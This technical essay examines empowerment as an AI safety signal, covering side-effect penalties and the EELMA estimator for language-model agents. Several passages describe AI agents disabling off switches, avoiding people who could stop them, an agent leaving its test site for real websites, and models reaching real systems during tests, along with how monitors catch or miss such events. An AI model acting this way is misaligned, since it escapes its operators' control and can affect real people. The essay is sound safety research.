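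However, the more empowered of two agents does not always do better. Suppose one agent can reliably reach either of two states, and another can aim for any of three but ends up in one of the other two 20% of the time. The first has 1 bit of empowerment and the second has 0.66. If the rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and each agent aims for its best state, the first earns 0.56 on average and the second earns 0.59. Ji and colleagues give a similar example.

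The bound also depends on uniform rewards. Myers and colleagues say that other reward distributions would need a correction term favouring states more likely to matter. Ji and colleagues prove that without uniformity, empowerment can be arbitrarily large while the benefit to the agent is close to zero. For example, ten switches that control ten lamps give an agent 10 bits, but these are worth nothing if reward depends only on whether a door is shut and no switch moves the door. In continuous worlds, uniform rewards may not be enough. An agent might have a huge number of distinguishable skills that all end within a millimetre of one another, and any reward that varies smoothly with position would be almost the same for all of them.

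People care a great deal about a few of a machine's states, such as whether it is switched off, and hardly at all about most of the others, so a uniform distribution describes their goals poorly. The bound is therefore better evidence that an agent could achieve many arbitrary goals than that it could do what its users are likely to ask.

### Waiting before an irreversible choice

Economists have a separate reason for valuing open options. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied decisions that do lasting damage to the environment, as did Claude Henry. According to the summary of their work in De Lara's *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (2018), the possibility of learning more should lead to fewer irreversible decisions now.

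Suppose an act that nobody can undo will turn out to be worth either +100 or −60, with equal odds. Acting now is worth 20 on average:

$$0.5 \times 100 + 0.5 \times (-60) = 20$$

Someone who waits to learn which value holds will act in the good case and do nothing in the bad one:

$$0.5 \times 100 + 0.5 \times 0 = 50$$

Waiting is therefore worth 30 more, before subtracting any loss from delay. Economists call this extra amount quasi-option value. It exists even for someone who is indifferent to risk, because it comes entirely from being able to use the information.

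Quasi-option value shrinks as the information gets less reliable. If the news is right 80% of the time, acting only on good news is worth 34 on average, so the gain from waiting falls to 14. If the news is right 62.5% of the time or less, acting has no expected loss even after bad news, so waiting gains nothing.

In all these cases, the choice between acting and not acting gives the agent 1 bit of empowerment before the act and none after it. This is true whether the information is perfect or worthless, and whether the stakes are 100 or 1. Empowerment can show that an option is still open, but the value of keeping it open depends on what the agent will learn and whether it will act on that information. This gap is the weakest point in using the economists' result to defend empowerment.

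Waiting can also close off options. De Lara notes that protecting the environment involves sunk costs, which may limit what people can consume later. A city that builds a flood barrier cannot get the money back if the sea doesn't rise.

The result is also less general than the example suggests. De Lara studies choices of degree, such as how much to consume now, and asks when the prospect of better information leads to a smaller first step. This "precautionary effect" is certain if the value of the information falls as the first step gets larger. In the all-or-nothing example it falls to zero, since information is useless after the act. With choices of degree, the prospect of information can also favor a larger first step. Someone eating a cake of unknown size, who will later learn its size, might eat less now to make better use of that news, or more because the news will protect them from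 running out unexpectedly. De Lara concludes that only a restricted class of preferences seems to produce the precautionary effect for every kind of information.

### Zero at breakdown

The last argument relies on an agent's empowerment falling to zero when it breaks down completely or dies. Salge and colleagues go further and treat zero empowerment as equivalent to death. An engineer could therefore monitor a machine's empowerment without listing all the ways the machine might fail, and any value above zero would show that it had not failed completely.

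The weak step is the claim that nobody has to define breakdown, because in a simulation the modeller does. For instance, an agent eaten by a predator has zero empowerment because of an assumption that Klyubin and colleagues make about dead agents. That assumption defines death, and the formula only turns the definition into a number. A real machine may not need such an assumption, because once its motor burns out, all commands have the same effect.

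Even so, zero empowerment and breakdown don't always occur together. A truck whose sensors have all failed has zero empowerment, because it can't perceive any of its effects, but it can still run someone over. A fault in an agent's decision-making may not change its potential empowerment. If a software error makes a robot drive in circles, its body could still go anywhere.

### Control by the agent and control over the agent

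All four arguments are about the agent's own control, meaning its ability to affect what it later observes. Safety also depends on people's ability to affect what the agent does. The formula for empowerment includes people only as part of the agent's surroundings. Salge and Polani therefore treat a robot's self-preservation, its protection of a human partner and its response to human actions separately in their proposed replacement for Asimov's laws of robotics.

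An agent's empowerment can rise while its operators' control over it falls. A drone that can hover or fly in any of four directions has log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits of empowerment over one step. Now suppose its operators have a button that shuts it down at once and, given what the drone knows, there is a 10% chance that they will press it during that step. A shutdown carries no information about which move the drone chose, so its empowerment is 0.9 × 2.32 = 2.09 bits. If the drone disables the button, its empowerment returns to 2.32 bits, and the operators lose their only means of stopping it. Theorems on power-seeking deal with incentives of this kind.

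Something similar happened when Song and colleagues tested language models on WebArena, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on copies of real websites. On the tasks set in a copy of Reddit, the model Qwen2.5-32B performed poorly, but its estimated empowerment was about as high as that of two better-performing models. In 40% of its runs it had left the test site for outside websites, including the real Reddit, and the wider range of pages raised its estimated empowerment. Song and colleagues call this "jailbreaking", although nothing they report indicates that the model was trying to escape.

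Suppose, then, that an agent is reorganising a company's files and its empowerment is high. To conclude that the staff could make it change course, one has to take several steps, each with its own premise:

1. *The agent has a high score, so it really can change course.* This requires an accurate model of the agent's situation and a sensor that covers the outcomes in question.
2. *It can change course, so it can make the change that the staff would want.* The desired outcome has to be among those still within reach. An agent might have a thousand ways to rearrange the files and no way to restore one that it has deleted.
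3. *It can make that change, so the staff can ask for it.* They have to notice the problem and have a way to send an instruction before the option disappears.
4. *They can ask for it, so the agent will do it.* The agent's behaviour has to depend on the instruction in the right way.

Potential empowerment cannot support the last of these steps, because whether the agent obeys depends on its controller, which potential empowerment leaves out. The agent that always walks north has as much potential empowerment as any other agent in its place, even if it ignores every request to turn around. Effective empowerment takes the agent's behaviour into account, but it can be high either because the agent follows a variety of instructions or because it makes a variety of choices of its own.

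The reverse inference is much stronger. Suppose people can affect an outcome O only by giving the agent an instruction C, which influences its actions A. The data-processing inequality then gives

$$I(C;O \mid s) \;\le\; I(A;O \mid s) \;\le\; \mathfrak{E}(s)$$

where the empowerment must be the closed-loop kind if the agent reacts to events as it goes. People's influence through the agent can never exceed the agent's own empowerment over the same outcome. If that empowerment is zero, no instruction will make a difference, however obedient the agent is. A fall in empowerment could therefore be a useful warning to people as well, even though a high value does not show that they are in control. The inequality does not cover people who can bypass the agent, for instance by cutting the power to a machine whose controls have jammed.

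## Can a fall in empowerment warn that an agent is closing off its own options?

Salge and Polani propose that a fall in empowerment in the direction an agent is moving can warn the agent that it is approaching breakdown or loss of control. A warning before an irreversible step would give the agent a chance to wait for better information. They describe a warning to the agent itself, but an outside monitor could also calculate empowerment if it had a good model of the effects of the agent's actions.

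A fall in empowerment gives more warning of some dangers than of others. When a passage narrows gradually, empowerment also falls gradually, and a monitor that measures it only at the agent's current position will detect the decline in time. At a cliff edge, empowerment stays high until the agent steps off, so the same monitor would respond too late. To give warning in both cases, a monitor has to measure empowerment in the states the agent could enter next, before the agent moves.

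### A robot that avoided tight passages

Researchers have tried part of this idea on a physical robot. *CORBYS cognitive control architecture for robotic follower* (Leu, Ristic-Durrant and colleagues, 2013) describes a control system for a mobile robot that follows a person. As Salge and Polani recount, the robot learned how its surroundings responded to its movements and calculated an empowerment score for each position on a floor map. It then weighed these scores against its distance from the person. The robot kept away from walls and obstacles, and avoided a narrow passage between itself and the person because the passage would have restricted its movement.

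The robot in that experiment used the score to choose its actions, not to trigger an alarm, so the result is little evidence of how often an alarm would be right. The passage also wasn't a trap, and the person was on the other side of it. Guckelsberger and Salge had a similar problem in a 2016 video-game experiment, which Salge and Polani also describe. A computer-controlled companion that maximised its own two-step empowerment would not follow the player through a corridor until the researchers added transfer empowerment, which in this case measured how much the companion's actions could affect what the player observed.

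An agent's empowerment can also fall because a person is nearby. Salge and Polani simulated a robot that shuts down whenever a person comes within a fixed distance. The robot's empowerment is zero within that distance and starts to fall just outside it, because the person might step closer. Just outside that distance is also where the person has the most influence over where the robot ends up. A fall in empowerment can therefore mean that people are gaining control of a robot, and a robot that always acted to prevent such a fall would keep away from anyone able to stop it.

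### One-way doors

Suppose an agent is in the hall of a building with 1,000 cells. It can reach 13 cells within two steps, the limit of its lookahead, so it has 3.70 bits of empowerment. Two doors lead out of the hall, and each locks permanently behind the agent if it goes through. One opens into a closet of 2 cells, where the agent would have 1 bit. Entering the closet would lower its empowerment by 2.70 bits and trigger the alarm.

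The other door leads down a chute to the middle of a sealed room, five cells by five. The agent can also reach 13 cells from there, so its score is still 3.70 bits and the alarm does not go off, although the agent can never again reach 975 of the building's 1,000 cells.

The loss shows up over a longer horizon. The table gives the agent's empowerment in bits. For simplicity, the hall's figures include what lies beyond the doors only in the last column.

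| Where the agent is | 2 steps | 3 steps | 10 steps | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 3.70 | 4.64 | 7.79 | 9.97 |
| Sealed room | 3.70 | 4.39 | 4.64 | 4.64 |
| Closet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When the agent enters the sealed room, empowerment measured over three steps drops by only 0.25 bits, which a monitor might dismiss, while empowerment measured over ten steps drops by more than 3 bits. But ten steps would also be too few for a larger sealed room of 21 cells by 21, because the walls would not block any ten-step path from the middle.

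A longer horizon also prevents some false alarms. An agent that walks from the open floor into a corner loses more than 1 bit of two-step empowerment, even though it can walk back out. In the sealed room, an agent can get from any cell to any other within eight steps, so its eight-step empowerment is 4.64 bits wherever it stands.

In a simple world, a fall in empowerment would be an exact warning if the horizon had no limit. Suppose nothing happens by chance, the agent can always wait, and it knows the whole map. Any outcome it can reach after a step was already reachable before the step, because the step was one of its options. Its empowerment can therefore never rise, and it falls only when the agent permanently loses some outcome.

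Looking that far ahead takes much more computation. One shortcut that Salge and Polani mention keeps only the most informative action sequences and extends those. This is risky for an alarm, because the only sequence that leads out of a room may be discarded early. Errors in the agent's model also accumulate over many steps, and listing the possible outcomes is even harder for agents built on language models.

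Changing the horizon can't remove the false alarm when the task itself requires an irreversible step. If a robot is ordered to carry a parcel into the closet and stay there, its empowerment falls by 2.70 bits when it succeeds, the same fall as if it had gone in by mistake. The monitor can't tell the two cases apart without information about the robot's task, the kind of information that empowerment was meant to make unnecessary.

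### A maze where knowledge raises the score

The agent in the building knew where everything was, but Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, calculated empowerment in a small maze where the agent starts out uncertain. Their agent follows active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent acts both to get the observations it prefers and to reduce its uncertainty.

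The maze has a left arm and a right arm. One arm, chosen at random with equal odds, contains cheese, and the other contains an electric shock. A cue in a third place shows which arm has the cheese. Both arms are traps, so once the agent enters one, every further action produces the same observation. The agent looks one step ahead and can go left, go right or visit the cue.

- *At the start* its empowerment is 1 bit. Going left and going right each lead to cheese or shock with even odds, so the agent cannot tell their results apart, and they count as a single action. The cue is the only distinct alternative.
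- *In either arm* its empowerment is 0.
- *After seeing the cue* its empowerment is log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. One arm now means cheese, the other means shock, and staying at the cue means seeing the cue again.

The score rises because the cue removes the agent's uncertainty about what each arm contains. In the formula for mutual information, H(O | A) falls to zero, so the agent can now choose an outcome instead of leaving it to chance. The maze itself doesn't change, and an observer who already knew where the cheese was would have calculated 1.585 bits from the start.

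An alarm based on the agent's own estimate of its empowerment will therefore respond to changes in what the agent knows as well as changes in its options. If the agent becomes less sure of its surroundings, the estimate may fall even though it has lost no options. New information could also raise the estimate and hide a real loss of options at the same time.

The maze gives the same false alarm as the parcel. In the best possible run, empowerment goes from 1 bit to 1.585 bits and then to 0, because the agent has to enter a trap to get the cheese. It also ends at 0 if the agent walks straight into the shock.

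Wilson and colleagues caution that their result depends on which observations count. In the standard software version of the maze, the agent also senses its position, so all three actions have distinguishable results and empowerment is at its maximum from the beginning. They suggest counting only the observations that the agent has preferences about, such as cheese and shock. Their other caution concerns what they call actual empowerment, which takes the agent's preferences into account and resembles effective empowerment. An agent that prefers cheese always visits the cue and then takes the cheese, so its actual empowerment is 0 throughout and can't fall to give a warning.

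### Penalising the lost outcomes themselves

Empowerment combines all outcomes into one total, so it cannot show which outcomes an agent has lost. Research on side effects, the unnecessary damage an agent does while carrying out a task, offers ways to compare outcomes one by one. The agent still receives a reward for its task, but also a penalty for the outcomes it puts out of reach.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, explain why a penalty for lower empowerment would not be enough. If an agent loses access to one state and gains access to another, its empowerment may not change. For example, an agent might replace a dish of sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase and receive no penalty when the vase breaks at the end of the belt.

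Their alternative is called relative reachability. The reachability of state y from state x is

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

where π is a way of behaving, N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y, and γ is a number up to 1 that makes distant states count for less. The penalty compares the agent's current state s with a baseline state s′:

$$d(s;s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{y}\max\big(R(s';y)-R(s;y),\,0\big)$$

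The relative reachability penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states in the world, with gains counted as zero so that they cannot cancel losses. In the one-way door example, with γ equal to 1 and the hall as the baseline, the penalty is 0.998 for the closet and 0.975 for the sealed room. Relative reachability therefore detects the loss that two-step empowerment missed. However, calculating it requires knowing which states are reachable from which, and Krakovna and colleagues say that the exact calculation is impractical beyond small grid worlds.

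The choice of baseline matters as much as the formula. Krakovna and colleagues compared three:

- *The starting state.* A diner was about to eat a dish of sushi at the end of a conveyor belt. Eating it would make the starting state unreachable, so the agent took the dish off the belt.
- *Inaction*, the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. The agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it broke. In the baseline the vase was broken, so the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.
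- *Stepwise inaction*, the state the world would be in if the agent had skipped only its latest action. This baseline avoided both kinds of behaviour, as long as the calculation also looked ahead for delayed effects.

In a third test, relative reachability led the agent to push a box aside instead of into a corner from which nobody could recover it. A simpler penalty, which checked only whether the baseline state was still reachable, failed because moving the box in either direction made that state unreachable, so both moves received the maximum penalty. These results are averages over 20 runs of each version. However, the researchers tuned the weight of each penalty in each world using a performance score hidden from the agent. The tests show that a good weight existed, but a designer who did not already know the right behaviour might not have found it.

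### Should gains count too?

Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, penalises gains in ability as well as losses. In this method, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, the designer supplies a set of auxiliary rewards, which stand in for goals the agent might have had. For each auxiliary reward i, the value Qᵢ(s, a) is the most that the agent could go on to collect after taking action a in state s. If ∅ means doing nothing, the agent's reward is

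$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

The baseline is stepwise inaction, and λ sets how cautious the agent is. The auxiliary rewards don't have to resemble anything people want. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and as few as five were enough to prevent side effects in one of their worlds. They argue that this works because many goals depend on the same abilities, so damage that interferes with a few arbitrary goals will usually interfere with the right one too.

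Penalising an agent for gains in ability, as well as losses, is meant to discourage it from disabling its off switch. Like the drone with the shutdown button, an agent that disables its off switch gains ability compared with doing nothing, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it.

Even a penalty on gains can fail if it compares acting with doing nothing over only one step. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step the agent stays on, each step counts for 0.996 as much as the one before, and the agent has two steps in which to disable the off switch. Disabling it at once is worth 1 / (1 − 0.996) = 250. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next, so the difference is only 1. Turner and colleagues therefore also model what happens if the agent keeps doing nothing after either choice. An agent that did nothing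 at first is then shut down, which is worth 0, so the difference is the full 250.

Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation (AUP) in five small grid worlds. In each, the agent had to avoid a different side effect: wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, saving a vase only to put it back on the belt, or blocking a pallet on its way to a person. AUP passed all five tests. A version that penalised only losses of ability failed the off-switch test, and relative reachability, with an inaction baseline, failed that test and the vase test. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five if it used AUP's baseline and also penalised gains. The evidence therefore favours those two design choices more than it favours AUP's measure of ability.

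Krakovna and colleagues also found that, with an inaction baseline, agents disabled the off switch when the penalty covered only losses and left it alone when it covered gains. But they note that a penalty on gains can prevent an agent from making changes that people want.

AUP has a version of the parcel problem. In Turner and colleagues' worlds, the episode ends when the agent reaches its goal, so it can no longer pursue any of the auxiliary rewards. AUP therefore penalizes finishing the task as the loss of every option, which reduces a reward of 1 for finishing to 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, the agent never finishes. It finishes at the default λ of 0.67 only because the designers set the reward for the task higher than the penalty.

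### Keeping future tasks possible

Side effects matter partly because people may want to use the same surroundings for something else later. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, turned this into an extra reward. The agent imagines that, after its current task, it will receive an unknown new one, which is to reach some randomly chosen state. In its basic form the extra reward is

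$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\,D(s)\sum_i F(i)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\right]$$

where F(i) is the probability of future task i, Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps needed to complete it from s, and β is the importance of future tasks. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before then.

This version rewards gains in ability, so the agent has a reason to take food away from a diner in case a later task involves the food. The remedy is to compare the agent with an imaginary one that has done nothing since the start and is now in state s′. The formula replaces Nᵢ(s) with the larger of Nᵢ(s) and Nᵢ(s′), so the slower agent determines the reward. The real agent loses no reward if a task would have become impossible anyway, and it isn't rewarded for becoming faster than the imaginary one.

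In a world without chance, this method creates the same incentives as relative reachability. Krakovna and colleagues proved that the agent then has no incentive to interfere with events to gain the extra reward. The equivalence suggests that the method would not stop an agent from disabling its off switch, since it does not penalise gains.

When the researchers calculated the reward exactly, their agent avoided side effects and interference in the four worlds small enough for the calculation. An agent rewarded for being able to return to its starting state also behaved well if the task could be done reversibly. But if the task required an irreversible action, such as collecting a coin that then disappeared, the agent could no longer return to its starting state, so the reward no longer discouraged other irreversible actions and it pushed boxes against walls. In the largest world, which had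 three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory. A neural-network approximation caused about one side effect per episode there, compared with three for an agent without the extra reward. The researchers set β as high as they could without stopping the agent from completing its task, which doesn't require knowing the side effects in advance.

The 2018 and 2020 papers recommend different baselines. The later one illustrates its choice with an agent that opens a door to go to the shops. If the agent leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With stepwise inaction, the agent is penalized when it opens the door. After that, the broken vase is part of the default outcome, so the agent has no reason to close the door. A baseline that runs from the start gives it a reason, but a baseline of that kind also led an agent to put a rescued vase back on the belt. Comparing with the original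 course of events encourages an agent to undo its effects, whether they are harmful or the purpose of the task.

All these methods measure what the acting agent itself could do later. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, count the prospects of others instead. In one version, the agent receives an extra reward at the end of its task in proportion to

$$\sum_V P(V)\,\min\big(V(s),V(s_0)\big)$$

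where each V is a possible measure of how well others could do from a state, P(V) is its probability, and s₀ is the starting state. The agent loses reward if it leaves others worse off than at the start and gains nothing by leaving them better off. It would have a reason to return a shared tool even if it never needed the tool again. The difficulty is that somebody has to supply the list of measures and their probabilities.

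### Work from 2026

Choosing the strength of the penalty has been a problem for all these methods. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends AUP by replacing the Q-values with any scoring function the designer chooses and by adjusting the penalty strength, λ, while the agent is working. It makes these adjustments with conformal methods, statistical techniques that tune a threshold in response to observed errors. This provides a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Because the guarantee applies to a rate, it is more useful for mistakes that are individually tolerable than for a loss so large that it must not happen even once.

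In *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes*, Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues (2026) address the different problem of how an agent can find out what is irreversible without a map. They train a neural network on recordings of past behaviour to estimate how long it takes to get from one situation to another. Training raises the estimates for random pairs of images but keeps consecutive images at most one step apart. Some recordings show an agent falling through ice, but none show it climbing out, so the estimated time to fall in stays short while the estimated time to get out becomes very long.

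The planner uses these estimates to compare routes. In one example, the direct route takes 10 steps but crosses ice that gives way half the time, leaving the agent stuck until the episode ends at step 50. Its expected time is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 steps, so a safe 20-step detour is better.

Over nine simulated tasks, the planner succeeded 66.8% of the time, compared with 60.0% for the next best method. In four tasks where the hazard was the main difficulty, a simplified planner succeeded 88.9% of the time when its estimates could differ between the way in and the way out, and 61.1% when they had to be the same in both directions. The full planner did poorly at pushing and carrying objects, partly because it looked only five steps ahead and so rarely completed the longer route that took a block safely around a pit.

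This approach avoids the false alarm over the parcel because the planner treats arrival at the goal as success, even if the agent can never leave. But it protects only the current goal, so an agent that broke a vase on the way would be penalized only if the damage delayed it. The network also learns only from the recordings, so if nobody in them walks back through an ordinary door, it may treat that door as one-way.

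## Can empowerment be measured in agents built on language models?

Researchers developed most of the methods above for grids and simulated robots. Many AI agents now work through text instead. A language model reads a web page or a program's output, writes an action, and reads the result. Song and colleagues developed a method called EELMA ("Estimating Empowerment of Language Model Agents") to measure empowerment in such agents. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) wrote in *EELMA*, a short early note, that they expected the project to produce a practical system for monitoring power-seeking.

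### Why counting states fails

In a small environment, researchers can estimate mutual information by counting how often each action leads from each state to each later state. Text makes those counts unreliable because one state can have many descriptions. "The agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" mean the same thing, but a program that compares strings counts them as two states.

The resulting error can make the estimate too low or too high. If every description of the agent's current position is worded differently, each apparent state occurs only once, with one action. There is then nothing to compare, so the estimate is zero however much control the agent has. If the current description stays the same but every later one is new, each action seems to have results that no other action produces. The estimate is then as high as it can be, even if the actions do nothing.

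When Song and colleagues had a small language model reword the observations from a grid world, the empowerment estimate from counting fell from 0.134 bits to 0.011. Counting is even harder with web pages. In their web tests, an agent could read up to 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) at each step, so few observations repeat exactly.

### How EELMA works

EELMA estimates effective empowerment, which Song and colleagues define as

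$$\mathcal{E} = \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[I(A;S_+\mid s)\big]$$

Here A is the agent's next action and S₊ is the state a random number of steps later, with nearer steps more likely. The average covers the states that the agent visits. The definition looks at one action at a time, not a whole sequence. The procedure has five steps:

1. Record many runs and divide them into triples: an observation o, the action a that the agent took, and a later observation o₊ from the same run.
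2. Use a pretrained language model to convert each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, which is how EELMA copes with rewording. A small network then compresses each list to 32 numbers.
3. Train a score f(o, o₊) that picks out the true later observation from a batch in which the others come from different runs. This kind of training is called contrastive.
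4. Train a score g(o, a, o₊) for the same job, with the action as an extra clue.
5. Subtract f from g and average the result over the triples.

The difference shows how much the action helps to predict what comes later. With enough training and large enough batches,

$$f \approx \log_2\frac{P(o_+\mid o)}{P(o_+)} \qquad g \approx \log_2\frac{P(o_+\mid o,a)}{P(o_+)}$$

Subtracting removes P(o₊), the overall probability of the later observation, and leaves a log-ratio whose average is the mutual information.

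Suppose an agent on a shop's admin page clicks "Orders" half the time and "Customers" the other half, and each link always leads to its own page. The orders page makes up 5% of all later observations in the data. When the agent clicks "Orders", f is log₂(0.5 / 0.05) = 3.32 and g is log₂(1 / 0.05) = 4.32. The click therefore scores g − f = 1 bit, the correct value for a reliable choice between two equally likely results.

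In practice, f and g each contain an error that depends on the page or the action, and these errors may not cancel. The training objective for each score gives a lower bound on the information it captures, but the difference between two lower bounds is not a lower bound. EELMA's estimates can therefore be too high or too low. In a grid world, EELMA's average estimate was 0.149 bits, while counting structured states gave 0.134 bits. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks of different sizes between rods, the average estimate was 0.223 bits, while counting gave 0.295 bits.

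### Tests in small games

Song and colleagues checked EELMA in text versions of these two games, where they could also calculate effective empowerment directly from the underlying states. An agent running on GPT-4o-mini moved around a grid with boxes, and another running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet rearranged four disks on three rods. EELMA's values for individual states had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the directly calculated values, where 1 would mean that both methods put the states in the same order.

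The differences between states also made sense. An agent shut in by fixed boxes scored very low, one with an open route scored higher, and one that could push the boxes scored higher still.

The evidence on rewording is less consistent. With reworded observations, EELMA's typical error was 0.048 bits in the grid and 0.127 in the Tower of Hanoi, compared with 0.302 and 0.438 for counting. But Song and colleagues report that EELMA's average for the reworded Tower of Hanoi was only 0.025 bits, when the true average was 0.295. These results are hard to reconcile, since an average that is 0.27 bits too low would normally mean a typical error larger than 0.127 bits.

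The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash was also asked to estimate empowerment from a definition and a summary of the observed moves. Its estimates were 10 to 25 times too high, but the comparison is unfair because the model was told to give a score from 0 to 10, while the other methods measure empowerment in bits.

Another experiment shows that EELMA measures behaviour. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason step by step before acting, estimated empowerment fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01 in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the Tower of Hanoi. The games still allowed the same moves, but the agents had become worse at using them.

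### Websites and customer service

Song and colleagues expected more empowered agents to do better at tasks, because of the bound linking effective empowerment to average reward. They tested this on WebArena with four models, including three from OpenAI. The table gives the share of tasks each OpenAI model completed and its estimated empowerment in bits.

| Site | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
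| GitLab (software projects) | 11%, 0.42 | 14%, 0.51 | 12%, 0.38 |
| Reddit (forum) | 5%, 0.42 | 14%, 0.71 | 17%, 0.39 |
| Shopping Admin (running a shop) | 9%, 0.36 | 15%, 0.46 | 17%, 0.36 |
| Shopping (buying from it) | 16%, 0.50 | 13%, 0.69 | 15%, 0.55 |

Song and colleagues report correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 between empowerment and reward on the first three sites, and no relationship on Shopping. They suggest that the Shopping tasks depend more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site, so extra influence over the pages doesn't help.

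The high correlations are based on very little data. Song and colleagues present them as rank correlations, but ordinary linear correlations calculated from their published averages for the three OpenAI models span exactly this range: 0.94 for GitLab, 0.86 for Reddit and 0.83 for Shopping Admin. Three pairs of unrelated numbers would have a correlation of at least 0.83 nearly a fifth of the time.

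The result also depends on how reward is defined. Song and colleagues gave less credit for a success that took more steps, which favoured GPT-4o over the slower o3. If reward is just the share of tasks completed, the Reddit correlation falls from 0.86 to 0.19. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the rank correlation between empowerment and their version of reward was 0.39. This was higher than for any of the simpler measures they tried, such as how varied the visited pages were, but too weak to predict how well a particular agent will do.

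Some of the noise may come from the benchmark. *WebArena Verified* audited all 812 WebArena tasks and found unclear goals and unreliable automatic checks.

Song and colleagues then tested three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model on τ-bench, in which an agent handles customer-service requests by calling software tools. On the airline tasks, which the models completed 28–34% of the time, empowerment and reward both rose with model size. Empowerment increased from 0.59 bits to 0.71 and then 0.74. On the retail tasks, scores fell as model size increased.

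All three models completed only 3–7% of the retail tasks. The smaller ones often invented tool calls, and different invalid calls produced different error messages. The agent's action therefore carried a lot of information about what it would observe next, which counts as influence under the definition, although it was of no use to the customer.

### What happens when an agent logs in

In the experiment closest to safety monitoring, Song and colleagues turned off WebArena's automatic login for Shopping Admin, so the agent had to find a page containing the username and password and enter them in the login form. It earned no reward for doing so. The researchers expected empowerment to rise when the agent logged in, because it could then reach and change much more of the site.

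GPT-4o logged in successfully in 137 of 182 runs when it could remember its previous step. Without that memory it failed in all 20 runs, and GPT-4o-mini failed in all 182. Song and colleagues then compared EELMA's scores for valid and invalid entries in GPT-4o's runs with memory, averaging within each run first:

| What the agent typed | Valid (bits) | Invalid (bits) | Chance of so large a gap if there were no real difference |
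|---|---|---|---|
| Username or password | 0.268 | −0.094 | Under 0.1% |
| Password only | 0.154 | −0.112 | Under 0.1% |
| Username only | 0.204 higher than invalid | – | 32% |

Song and colleagues suggest that the result for usernames is weak because a correct username gains the agent nothing until it also enters the right password. Their figures for individual entries don't fit this explanation well, since valid usernames averaged 0.448 bits and valid passwords only 0.210. A simpler one is that the agent typed 22 invalid usernames, too few for a reliable comparison.

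The negative values must be errors, because neither mutual information nor the expected score for any one action can be below zero. Averaged over what really follows an action, a correct prediction that takes the action into account is never worse than one that ignores it. The scores for invalid entries are therefore too low by roughly a tenth of a bit or more. Song and colleagues attribute the negative scores to limited data and imperfect approximation. The error may differ for valid entries, so the true gap could be smaller or larger than the measured one.

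A successful login can also score lower than a failed one, because the score for a single action measures how much its results differ from what usually happens at that point, whether the agent gains access or loses it. Suppose an agent types the right password 80% of the time and gets in, and otherwise types a wrong one and stays out. The right password scores log₂(1 / 0.8) = 0.32 bits, and the wrong one scores log₂(1 / 0.2) = 2.32 bits. If the agent always typed the right password, the login would score 0.

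The low scores for failed logins therefore don't follow from the definition. The agent may have tried again and logged in, which would make its later observations resemble the usual ones, or the low scores may come from estimation error. A monitor could test the original idea more directly by comparing the average empowerment of the pages the agent visits before and after it logs in.

### When the agent left the test site

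Qwen2.5-32B's high score on the Reddit tasks came from runs in which it left the test site. This happened in 43 of 106 runs, more than double the rate of any other model. It made 130 visits to the real Reddit and 41 to Reddit's help pages, and it opened 49 blank pages. The model seems to have confused the test site, a copy of Reddit, with the real one. Its permitted actions also included going to any web address, so it did not have to bypass any restriction to leave.

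The model was failing its tasks, so its high score is an error if empowerment is used to measure ability. But the estimate may have been right about the agent's influence, since its choices determined which pages it saw.

A safety monitor should count the case as a detection, whatever its cause, because the agent was acting outside the area its operators had set up for it, on a public website where its actions could have affected real people. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes a much more serious case, in which several Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

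Anthropic has since begun monitoring for such events. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier for detecting models that try to escape a test environment or unexpectedly get internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

However, EELMA's score would have been a poor way to flag Qwen. Qwen's empowerment was similar to that of GPT-4o-mini and o3 and well below GPT-4o's 0.71 bits, so any threshold low enough to flag Qwen would also have flagged GPT-4o. Qwen stood out only because its score was high for a model that earned so little reward, and a monitor that needs reward data is no longer independent of the task. A list of permitted web addresses would have caught every departure at the first step.

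### What a monitor could do

The main attraction of EELMA is that nobody has to list the dangerous actions in advance. It also needs little extra computing, which Song and colleagues put at about 5% of what it took to collect the runs for WebArena. Their empowerment estimates stabilized after about half of the data. A company with thousands of agent transcripts could use the scores to choose which steps a person should read first, a kind of preliminary screening that Song and colleagues suggest.

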